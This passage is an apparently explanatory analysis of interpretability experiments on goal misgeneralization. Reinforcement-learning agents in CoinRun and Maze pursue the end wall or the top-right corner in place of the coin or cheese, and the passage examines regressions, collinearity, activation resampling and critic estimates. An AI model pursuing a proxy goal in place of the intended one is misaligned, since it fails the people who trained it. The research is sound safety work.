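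Always predicting "reaches the cheese" would be right 71.4 percent of the time. Six of the 11 measurements did better than that on their own:

| Distance | Accuracy on its own |
|---|---|
| Cheese to the 5 × 5 corner region, straight line | 77.5% |
| Cheese to the top-right square, straight line | 77.3% |
| Cheese to the decision square, straight line | 76.1% |
| Cheese to the decision square, steps | 75.4% |
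| Cheese to the 5 × 5 corner region, steps | 73.5% |
| Cheese to the top-right square, steps | 73.2% |

All six measures had negative weights, so the mouse was more likely to reach cheese that was nearer by any of them. The distances from the decision square to the corner didn't help predict the outcome on their own, and neither did the cheese's distance from the bottom left of the grid. Grietzer included the distance from the bottom left because it depends only on where the cheese is in the picture, whereas the top-right square changes position with the size of the maze. That distance's failure to predict the outcome is only weak evidence that the mouse responds to the maze's own corner, because the measurement is crude. In the largest maze, it gives cheese in the top-left corner about the same value as cheese 70 percent of the way along the diagonal from the bottom left to the top right.

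Three distances together predicted the outcome with 82.4 percent accuracy, reducing the error rate from 28.6 to 17.6 percent of mazes. The last column below gives the accuracy after removing each distance and keeping the other two.

| Distance | Weight | Accuracy without it |
|---|---|---|
| Cheese to the top-right square, straight line | −1.405 | 75.9% |
| Decision square to cheese, steps | −0.577 | 81.9% |
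| Decision square to cheese, straight line | −0.516 | 81.7% |

Even a perfect model couldn't reach 100 percent accuracy, because the agent draws each action at random from its probabilities. If the agent would reach the cheese in 70 percent of runs through a maze, the best possible prediction for a single run is right only 70 percent of the time.

The weights can't be per square. At −1.405 per square, moving the cheese ten squares farther from the corner would divide the odds of success by more than a million. Grietzer must have put the distances on a common scale first, most likely in standard deviations from the average. On that reading, a maze with average distances gives

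p = 1 / (1 + e^(−1.355)) ≈ 0.79

where 1.355 is the constant. Moving the cheese one standard deviation farther from the corner lowers this to about 0.49. Mini and colleagues warn against leaning on the size of the weights, though, and rely on their signs and on how stable those are.

### Near in steps and near in the picture

Suppose the cheese is ten steps from the decision square in two mazes. The path is straight in the first, so the cheese is ten squares away, but in the second it doubles back, leaving the cheese only two squares away on the other side of a wall. According to the regression, the mouse is more likely to get the cheese in the second maze. If its behavior depended only on how long the cheese takes to reach, it should be equally likely to get it in both.

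Mini and colleagues concluded that visual closeness itself prompts the agent to pursue the cheese. The whole maze is always on the screen, but distant cheese can still have little influence on the network's choice. The network's image-processing layers combine information only from neighboring parts of the picture, and information from distant parts is fully combined only near the end of the network. This makes an effect of visual distance plausible, but the regression doesn't test this mechanism.

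Training also gave the agent little reason to distinguish nearness in the picture from nearness in steps. With the cheese in the 5 × 5 corner region, the decision square was nearly always there too, so the cheese was close to it in the picture and usually in steps. An agent could learn to respond to either kind of nearness, much as it could learn to pursue either the cheese or the corner.

Before the work began, Alexander Turner, who supervised the project, had proposed testing whether straight-line distance has an effect when step distance is equal. The group therefore didn't pick this effect out of 11 measurements after seeing the results. The effect is still hard to establish from the data because the two distances are so closely related.

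### Two distances that rise and fall together

In the kept mazes, the step distance and straight-line distance from the decision square to the cheese have a correlation of 0.886. Dan Braun warned in a comment on the group's first post that this kind of correlation, called collinearity, could make even the sign of a weight misleading.

The usual measure of the problem is the variance inflation factor. To calculate it for one distance, you predict that distance from the others and find the share of its variation, R², that they account for. The factor is then

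1 / (1 − R²)

For two distances with a correlation of 0.886, R² is about 0.785 and the variance inflation factor is about 4.65. Peli reports 4.64 and 4.66 for the pair, just above the usual warning level of 4. The uncertainty in each weight is about √4.65, or 2.2, times what it would be if the distances were unrelated. The 5,239 mazes therefore separate the two effects about as precisely as 1,100 mazes with unrelated distances would. The cheese's straight-line distance to the corner doesn't have this problem, since its factor is 1.05.

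The accuracies are consistent with this. Accuracy is 77.3 percent with the distance to the corner alone, and adding both distances between the cheese and the decision square raises it by 5.1 points. Removing either of those two lowers it by only 0.5 or 0.7 points, or about 26 or 37 of the 5,239 mazes. The cheese's distance from the decision square clearly helps predict the outcome, but it is much less clear which of the two measures matters.

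Grietzer began with the six distances that were useful on their own. Two of them, the straight-line distances from the cheese to the top-right square and to the corner region, are almost the same measurement, with variance inflation factors of about 108, so it isn't surprising that one received a weight of −2.522 and the other +0.282. He kept only the three distances whose weights stayed negative.

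Mini and colleagues repeated the six-distance regression on 2,000 random splits, and only those three weights kept the same sign throughout. This is reassuring, but it is weaker evidence than it seems because the splits all reuse the same mazes, and any two training sets share about 80 percent of them.

The group also ran regressions on 200 random subsets of the distances. According to the paper, none of the three weights changed sign in these regressions either. Peli reports "a few sign flips" for the cheese's straight-line distance to the corner and none for the other two. The two accounts may refer to subsets drawn from different lists. The paper specifies the six useful distances, which have only 63 possible subsets, while a reply under the first post refers to a larger set.

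A more serious discrepancy is the sign of the weight on straight-line distance from the decision square to the cheese. In the six-distance regression, this weight is +0.523 in the paper's table and −0.523 in the forum post. The other numbers match. The paper's table is probably missing a minus sign, because the paper's text describes the weight as stable and the three-distance regression gives −0.516. As printed, though, the table contradicts the paper's claim about visual nearness.

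Testing the agent in new mazes is a better check than splitting the same data in new ways. Grietzer ran the agent in a second batch of 10,000 mazes, and most of the results held up. But removing the straight-line distance from the decision square to the cheese no longer reduced accuracy. Peli calls this the biggest source of doubt about the distance's effect and describes the evidence for that effect as weak. The paper reports only that the conclusions held on a second dataset. Its main text presents the effect with more confidence than the second batch supports, although its appendix is more cautious.

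*Exploring shard-like behavior* (2024) tested the same agent in 15 × 15 mazes without walls. Cheese changed the agent's preferred moves nearby but had little effect farther away. Its effect on the network's internal activity also faded at about four squares diagonally, which is also the greatest distance possible within the 5 × 5 training region. These results support the idea that cheese attracts the agent mainly at close range. They don't show whether the number of steps or the straight-line distance matters, because without walls the first is never more than about 1.4 times the second. The agent had also never seen a maze without walls, and in the middle of one it showed no clear preference for the corner either.

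### Discounted reward

Discounting is a simpler explanation for the effect of distance. Training makes later reward worth slightly less, so a mouse that valued both the cheese and the corner might choose whichever took fewer steps. It would then go to the cheese less often when the cheese was farther away, as in the regression, and more often when the corner was farther away.

The group found signs of this second effect but treated them as a statistical artifact. In the first post, Mini and colleagues listed four useful distances instead of three. The fourth, from the decision square to the corner, had a positive weight. They had expected a negative one, because a maze whose decision square is far from the corner looks less like the training mazes. A commenter suggested that the positive weight made sense because the mouse is more likely to choose the cheese when the corner takes more effort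 to reach.

The later regressions are consistent with the reader's suggestion. A maze has no loops, so the route from the cheese to the corner always passes through the decision square. It follows that

steps from cheese to corner = steps from decision square to cheese + steps from decision square to corner

When Grietzer added the number of steps from the cheese to the corner as a fourth distance, accuracy rose from 82.4 to 84.1 percent, and the new distance had a weight of +1.099. If the distance from the decision square to the cheese stays the same, the cheese-to-corner distance can grow only if the corner is farther from the decision square. The positive weight therefore means that the mouse chose the cheese more often when the corner was farther away.

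Peli Grietzer gives three reasons for dismissing such results: the extra distances help only when their signs differ from those in the single-distance regressions, the gains in accuracy don't add up when he includes several at once, and the effects don't match any intuitive mechanism. None of these is decisive. The reader's suggestion is an intuitive mechanism, since a longer walk to the corner makes the cheese the better choice. When the decision square is far from the corner, the cheese often is too, and cheese far from the corner makes success less likely, so the two effects could cancel in a regression that includes only one distance. The gains also wouldn't add up if the extra distances measured much the same thing. When Grietzer added the straight-line distance from the decision square to the corner region, its weight was +1.239, and the weight on the steps from cheese to corner fell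 to +0.038. Both distances are larger when the corner is farther from the decision square. Together they improved accuracy by 2.1 points, more than either kind of distance to the cheese did on its own.

Discounting still can't explain the strongest predictor, the straight-line distance between the cheese and the corner. If the steps to the cheese and to the corner stay the same, this distance shouldn't matter to a mouse that only discounts reward. Yet removing it from the three-distance regression lowers accuracy by 6.5 points. Mini and colleagues illustrate the effect with a mouse that makes a four-square detour for cheese near the corner in one maze but won't make a two-square detour for cheese farther from the corner in another.

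The training discount was also slight. At 0.999 per step, 20 extra steps reduce the cheese's value by only about 2 percent. A mouse that always chose the more valuable option would respond to even a small difference, but one that chose options in proportion to their value would barely respond.

Against the discounting explanation, Peli argues that the effects of straight-line distance seem to rule out fixed values for the cheese and the corner, because discounting depends only on the number of steps. Given the second batch's results, this argument is stronger for the cheese's distance to the corner than for its distance to the decision square. The group prefers shard theory, which describes a trained agent as a collection of influences that become active in different situations. On this view, cheese near the corner attracts the mouse more because it resembles the cheese that brought reward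 in training.

Grietzer also suggests a rival explanation, in which the mouse gains some value on every turn from being close to the corner and a fixed amount from touching the cheese. It discounts future value and plans as if the run continues after it reaches the cheese. Such a mouse gives up little by collecting cheese near the corner, because it stays close to the corner throughout the detour. Grietzer doubts that this explanation would predict the agent's behavior well but thinks it deserves a test. The regression can't determine whether it is right, partly because the data include only one decision per maze and so can't show whether the mouse's priorities change as it moves.

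### Agents trained with other corner regions

Mini and colleagues ran regressions on the same three distances for the 13 agents with regions from 3 × 3 to 15 × 15, using about 550 mazes per agent. They left out the 1 × 1 and 2 × 2 agents, which didn't pursue cheese outside the corner. If an agent almost never goes to the cheese, the distances have little variation to explain.

The cheese's distance to the corner and the number of steps from the decision square to the cheese both had negative weights for every agent. The weight for the straight-line distance from the decision square to the cheese was negative for nine agents (close to zero in three of them), exactly zero for three and positive for one. Each agent came from a separate training run, so the first two effects evidently don't depend on one unusual run. The straight-line effect may exist in only some agents, or 550 mazes may be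 too few to detect it reliably.

The 5 × 5 agent shows how little a sample of this size can reveal about the third effect:

| Weights for the 5 × 5 agent | Steps to cheese | Straight line to cheese | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 5,239 mazes | −0.577 | −0.516 | −1.093 |
| About 550 mazes | −0.348 | −0.745 | −1.093 |

The sums match exactly by coincidence, but the pattern is typical of collinearity. The data determine the combined effect of the two distances fairly well and leave it uncertain how much each one contributes.

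### What generated mazes leave tangled

The generator varies many things at once, but the regression can account only for the 11 that the researchers measured, which don't include maze size. The kept mazes are between 7 and 25 squares wide, since the corner region covers the smaller ones completely. Cheese can be at most about 8.5 squares from the corner in the smallest of these and about 34 in the largest. If the mouse got lost more often in large mazes, the apparent effects of all three distances would partly reflect maze size. Using the fixed-size mazes in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, or comparing only mazes of the same size, would remove this confound.

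A long path can also lower the success rate without affecting what the mouse prefers. If the mouse had a 2 percent chance of turning away for good on each step toward the cheese, it would complete a 5-step path about 90 percent of the time and a 30-step path about 55 percent of the time. Peli acknowledges this problem, and in his hand-edited mazes he looked at the probability of the first move toward the cheese instead of whether the mouse eventually reached it.

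Logistic regression assumes that each extra step changes z by the same amount. But when Mini and colleagues plotted success against the cheese's position relative to the corner, the relationship wasn't linear, and the effect of steps may not be linear either. The twentieth step might change z less than the second, for example. In a winding maze, straight-line distance also tends to grow more slowly than the number of steps, so including it could improve the predictions by correcting for a nonlinear effect of steps, even if the mouse responded only to steps.

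A more direct test would use mazes of one size in which the path from the decision square to the cheese is exactly ten steps long. It would check whether the mouse turns toward the cheese more often when the straight-line distance is two squares than when it is ten. Also matching the mazes on their distances to the corner would leave fewer usable mazes, but the generator can produce as many as the test needs.

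## Changing one feature at a time for a trained agent

Generated levels differ in many ways at once, so even 5,239 mazes weren't enough to determine whether the mouse responds to straight-line distance as well as steps. An experimenter can instead change one thing in the picture a trained agent sees. The original group's agents suit this approach because they have no memory. The experimenter can put the mouse on any square, or a coin anywhere in a level, and read the probability of each move from the network without first playing to that point.

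### The critic and the coin

Langosco and colleagues first examined what the CoinRun agent's critic responds to. They compared its estimates for 950 images from several stages of a level, with and without a coin in view. The estimates were much higher at the end of the level than elsewhere, and the coin made no discernible difference at any stage.

A critic that tracked the coin should have reacted strongly. Suppose the end wall is 300 steps away and a coin is 30 steps away. As a share of the full reward, a prize at the wall is worth

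0.999³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.74

and a prize at the coin's position is worth

0.999³⁰ ≈ 0.97

so adding the coin should raise the estimate by about 0.23. A much smaller effect could have gone unnoticed, especially if 950 is the total for all stages and both conditions.

If a coin in the middle of a level doesn't affect the critic's estimate, the estimate isn't necessarily wrong. The critic learns to predict the reward this particular agent will earn, and the agent earns nothing from a coin it runs past. The estimates at the end of the level are harder to justify, because an agent that stays at a bare wall gets no reward, yet the critic's estimate there is about as high as when the coin is in its usual place.

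The group also made attribution maps, which show how much the critic's estimate would change if each pixel changed slightly. The end wall stood out at least as much as the coin. The direction of the effects was hard to interpret, since a saw sometimes seemed to raise the estimate. Langosco and his co-authors concluded only that the wall appears to matter more than the coin, though the coin may still matter somewhat. Such maps can also miss the effect of removing an object. If the wall has already pushed the estimate close to its maximum, dimming the coin slightly may not change it. Comparing images with and without the coin avoids this problem.

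### Why the coin can look important on ordinary levels

A different CoinRun agent, released in 2020, did seem to value the coin. The researchers who trained it traced its critic's estimates to objects in the picture and found that, on ordinary levels, coins generally raised the estimated chance of success. Once, the network apparently treated a curved yellow-brown shape in the background, next to a wall, as a coin, and the estimate rose from 95 to 98 percent for a single step.

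The two results are compatible, because on ordinary levels a coin and a long wall always appear together at the end. Suppose the estimate should rise by 2 points when the end comes into view. A network can achieve this in several ways:

| Effect of the coin | Effect of the wall | Coin and wall together | Coin alone | Bare wall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| +1 | +1 | +2 | +1 | +1 |
| +3 | −1 | +2 | +3 | −1 |
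| 0 | +2 | +2 | 0 | +2 |

All three networks are equally accurate on the training levels. Telling them apart requires pictures that contain a coin or a wall but not both.

The original group also ran this published agent on levels with moved coins, where it ignored the coin just as their own agents did. When they applied the same tracing tools to these levels, the coin generally no longer counted in favor of success. A single feature inside the network had clearly detected coins on ordinary levels, but on the new levels several features responded to coins, and some of them also responded to saws or colored ground. The group found this somewhat inconclusive. The network evidently responds to coins in some way, but the response depends on what is around them.

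The coin's position in the picture may also matter. The agent is always at the center, and on ordinary levels the coin is always ahead of it, so coins never appeared in the left half of the picture during training. The agent that Armstrong and colleagues show jumping at the right-hand wall had the coin behind it, where a network trained on ordinary levels never has to recognize one.

One complication in testing the 2020 agent is that it had learned the original CoinRun, not the Procgen version. Cobbe and colleagues designed the original so that existing algorithms could learn to play it nearly perfectly, and they say the Procgen version is significantly more difficult because it lacks the original's velocity display. The 2020 agent's coin feature even responded to the part of the display that indicates full speed to the right. If the moved-coin levels lacked the display, the agent was missing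 information it normally used and may have misjudged some jumps. That could explain a missed coin on a ledge, but it doesn't easily explain running past coins in general.

The 2020 agent had also trained for about 2 billion steps, ten times as many as the original group's agents, and it failed only about 1 in 200 ordinary levels. Insufficient training therefore probably does not explain its behavior on the moved-coin levels.

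### A wall the agent can walk through

In unmodified levels, an agent that heads for the end wall and an agent that simply moves right behave identically. Langosco and colleagues distinguished the two by making the wall passable. An agent heading for the wall should stop there, or come back if it overshoots. Their agent reached the wall in 114 runs and kept going right every time. If it had at least a 2.6 percent chance of stopping or turning back in each of those runs, the probability of it never doing so would be less than 5 percent.

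In a typical run, the critic's value estimate peaked around step 35, when the agent was just left of the wall, where the coin normally is. The researchers concluded that the actor had learned to move right, the critic had learned to value the wall, and neither had learned to value the coin.

This disagreement can persist because training never exposes it. Every successful training run ended when the agent touched the coin, so the agent never took a step beyond the wall. If it had, the critic's estimate would have dropped after the step, and PPO would have made the step less likely. The disagreement also means that fixing the critic might not be enough. Langosco and his co-authors point out that an agent could pursue the wrong goal even if its critic had learned the true value of every situation.

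The passable wall favors "move right" over "move to the wall", but it doesn't distinguish a goal of getting as far right as possible from a habit of pressing the right button, since either would take the agent through. A more informative level would continue beyond the wall and require a short detour to the left, for example around an overhang. An agent with the goal would take the detour if it had the skill, while an agent with only the habit would get stuck.

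The agent also had no practice at stopping, because every successful training run ended as soon as it arrived. Even an agent aiming for the wall might overshoot it and then see it on the left of the picture, where it had never seen an end wall. The trained agent's failure to turn back is therefore weaker evidence against that aim than its failure to slow down.

### Lengthening the path to the cheese

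In Maze, Peli Grietzer and Alexander Turner edited walls by hand to lengthen the path to the cheese without moving the cheese, the decision square or the corner. In this small illustrative example, the mouse is at the decision square, D, the cheese is at C, and the route from D to the corner is not drawn.

```
Short path           Long path

C  .  .  .  D        C  #  .  .  D
.  #  #  #  #        .  #  .  #  #
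.  .  .  .  .        .  .  .  .  .
```

In the first version, the cheese is four steps to the left. In the second, one new wall blocks the direct path and one new opening leads around it, which makes the path eight steps long. Both versions have the same straight-line distance of four squares and the same first move toward the cheese, and neither maze has loops. If the edit had changed the first move from left to down, a general preference for one of these directions could have affected the result.

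Edits that lengthened the path reliably made the agent less likely to move toward the cheese. Mini and colleagues show one pair of mazes with a large difference. These edits are better evidence than the regressions that step distance affects the agent's behavior, because they changed the number of steps while keeping the straight-line distances fixed. But the researchers describe their experience with these edits as extensive and non-rigorous, and they don't report how many mazes they edited or how much the probabilities changed.

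The reverse edit would change the straight-line distance between the decision square and the cheese while keeping the number of steps fixed. This is harder because at least one of the two has to move. If the cheese moves, it also has to stay equally far from the corner, and the path has to bend just enough to keep its length. Peli reports only limited experience with such edits, with mixed results that were often suggestive but hard to interpret. The hand-edited mazes therefore don't resolve the doubt that the regressions left about this distance.

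In all these edits, Peli measured the probability that the agent's first move at the decision square was toward the cheese. He chose this measure because a longer path gives the agent more chances to take a wrong turn even if its goal stays the same, and later mistakes can't affect the first move. He suspected the same measure would also have given clearer results in the regressions, but collecting it for thousands of mazes takes considerably more work.

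An agent without memory will often recover after stepping back by mistake, because it has the same chance of taking each action when it returns to the square. A slip matters most at a junction, where it can lead the agent into another part of the maze.

### Whether the mouse registers the cheese

The mouse might pass up distant cheese because the network barely detects it. Mini and colleagues investigated this in the agent trained with cheese in the top-right 5 × 5 squares. About halfway through the network, the image is represented by 128 channels, each a 16 × 16 grid of numbers. The researchers found 11 channels with high values at the cheese's location, even after they moved the cheese.

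A channel can track the cheese without affecting what the agent does, so the researchers tested the channels' effect by activation resampling. They ran the network on one maze and recorded the activations of the 11 channels. They then ran it on another maze, replaced the activations of those channels with the recorded ones, and let the network finish running. If the channels matter only because they carry the cheese's location, a recording from a maze with cheese in the same place should not change the agent's behavior, and a recording with the cheese elsewhere should make the agent act as if the cheese were there.

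In 200 mazes, recordings with the cheese in a different place changed the agent's most likely move at the decision square 40 percent of the time, compared with 11 percent for recordings with the cheese in the same place. The difference of 29 percentage points has a standard error of about 4 points, so it is very unlikely to be due to chance.

The 40 percent figure doesn't mean the agent registers the cheese in only 40 percent of mazes. Two different cheese locations often require the same first move. The agent also tends to ignore cheese far from the corner, whether the cheese is real or comes from a recording. The other 117 channels still come from the original picture, and some of them probably carry the real location too, because moving the actual cheese redirected the agent more effectively than editing the 11 channels did.

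The 11 percent suggests that the channels carry more than the cheese's location, and a second test supports this. The researchers measured the average change in the agent's move probabilities over every open square of 30 mazes, and repeated the test with 11 other channels chosen at random:

| Channels replaced | Recording with cheese in the same place | Recording from any maze |
|---|---|---|
| 11 cheese-tracking channels | 0.88% | 1.26% |
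| 11 other channels | 0.60% | 0.54% |

The changes are small partly because most squares have only one sensible way onward. As expected, only the cheese-tracking channels had a larger effect when the cheese's location could differ. But their effect was still 0.88 when the location stayed the same, about 70 percent of the 1.26 measured when it could differ. Mini and colleagues acknowledge that these results are weaker than they should be if the channels carried only the cheese's location. They suggest that they may have picked channels with an unusually strong influence on behavior in general.

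They also recorded how the network's activity differed with and without cheese in the same maze, with the mouse at its starting square, then subtracted that difference from the network's activity throughout the maze. In 100 mazes, this made the agent much less likely to turn toward the cheese at the decision square. In some mazes, it had exactly the same effect as removing the cheese from the picture, but in at least one it didn't. Adding the difference instead had little effect. In the group's first post, Mini and colleagues plausibly suggest that a stronger signal makes no difference if the network already detects the cheese well.

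These results make poor visibility an unlikely general explanation for this agent's choices. They don't apply to the agents trained with cheese in a single square, which didn't need to find the cheese.

### Habitual routes

The mouse always starts in the bottom left, and in training its runs nearly always ended near the top right. It may reach cheese along the way between these corners more often just because it passes close by. To examine this, Mini and colleagues took 100 mazes, put the cheese on every open square in turn, and compared the results with those from the same mazes without cheese.

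They scored each square by its normalized path probability. If the direct path from the start to a square has t steps and the agent makes the correct moves with probabilities p₁ to pₜ, the score is

P = (p₁ × p₂ × … × pₜ)^(1/t)

This is the geometric mean of the probabilities, which removes the effect of path length. An agent with a 98 percent chance of making the correct move at every step scores 0.98 on both a 10-step path and a 30-step path. The score isn't the probability of arriving. An agent that scores 0.7 on a 20-step path has less than a one in a thousand chance of following it without deviating.

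The score can also hide a clear refusal. Suppose the agent has a 99 percent chance of making the correct move everywhere except the decision square, where it turns toward the cheese only 5 percent of the time. On a 30-step path, its chance of going directly to the cheese is under 4 percent, but its score is

(0.99²⁹ × 0.05)^(1/30) ≈ 0.90

On a 5-step path, the same refusal gives a score of about 0.54. The measure helps map where the agent tends to go, but the first move at the decision square is better evidence of whether it chooses the cheese.

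Even in mazes without cheese, squares near the usual path from the bottom left to the top right scored higher than squares farther away. An experimenter who looked only at mazes with cheese could mistake this difference for a stronger attraction to cheese near that path.

To check how much the usual route to the corner matters, the researchers edited some of the cheese-tracking channels, with no cheese in the maze, so that the network acted as if a given square were a target. Scores were lower for squares farther from the route, but this was also true in the unedited network. The ratio of the edited score to the unedited score was above 1 at every distance, so the edit made squares more likely destinations even when they were far from the route.

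For example, suppose the unedited scores are 0.8 near the route and 0.5 far from it, and the edit raises them to 0.9 and 0.6. The far square still has the lower score, but its ratio is 1.2, against 1.125 for the near one. A score can't exceed 1, so the ratio has less room to rise for a square that starts at 0.8 than for one that starts at 0.5. The effect of distance also partly reflects maze size, because only large mazes have squares far from the route. The researchers plotted these ratios only for edited channels. They show the results for real cheese as maps, where the comparison with the empty maze is less exact.

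The agent also does more than repeat one direction. Trim and Grayston (2024), in *Mechanistic Interpretability of Reinforcement Learning Agents*, tested one of the original group's maze agents in a few hand-made mazes. In a maze without cheese, it moved up with more than 80 percent probability. To check whether this was just a habit of moving up, they built a maze where the agent could move up but the way to the corner was to the left. It moved left with 96 percent probability.

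They also considered whether the agent used the corner as a stopping point on the way to the cheese. When they put the mouse in the corner and the cheese in the bottom left, the agent had less than a 10 percent chance of taking the move that led toward the cheese. This counts against the idea, though each of these results comes from a single maze.

Nearer the network's output, some channels encode directions. In the agent trained on the 5 × 5 region, one such channel is strongly active when the mouse should go up. It reliably indicates the way to the cheese when the cheese is in the training region, but often indicates the way to the corner when the cheese is elsewhere. In 1,000 mazes with cheese in the bottom-right corner, setting this channel to zero raised the share of runs that reached the cheese from 40 to 52 percent. The channel clearly affects behavior, but the cheese in these mazes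 is rarely upward, so weakening any tendency to go up would probably help the mouse reach it. Placing the cheese in the top left would be a fairer test, since the mouse would then have to go up to reach it.

An agent can also form a habit of pursuing goals in a certain order. In stock Heist levels with all three locks, the player has to collect the blue, green and red keys in that order before it can reach the gem. A more recent experiment tested an agent trained on this game in a cross-shaped maze with no locks and one object in each arm. The agent could have gone straight to the gem, but it took the blue key first 93 percent of the time. The objects' positions varied, so a preference for one arm doesn't explain this. In Keys and Chests, too, a learned order could make an agent collect keys it no longer needs.

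The Heist agent's network was also organized differently. In a T-shaped maze where only the object at the end of one arm changed, the same channels responded to the gem and to all three keys, but with different strengths. Zeroing the channels in one part of a maze kept the agent away from that part, whichever object was there. Anyone repeating the resampling test in Keys and Chests therefore can't assume that keys and chests have their own channels.
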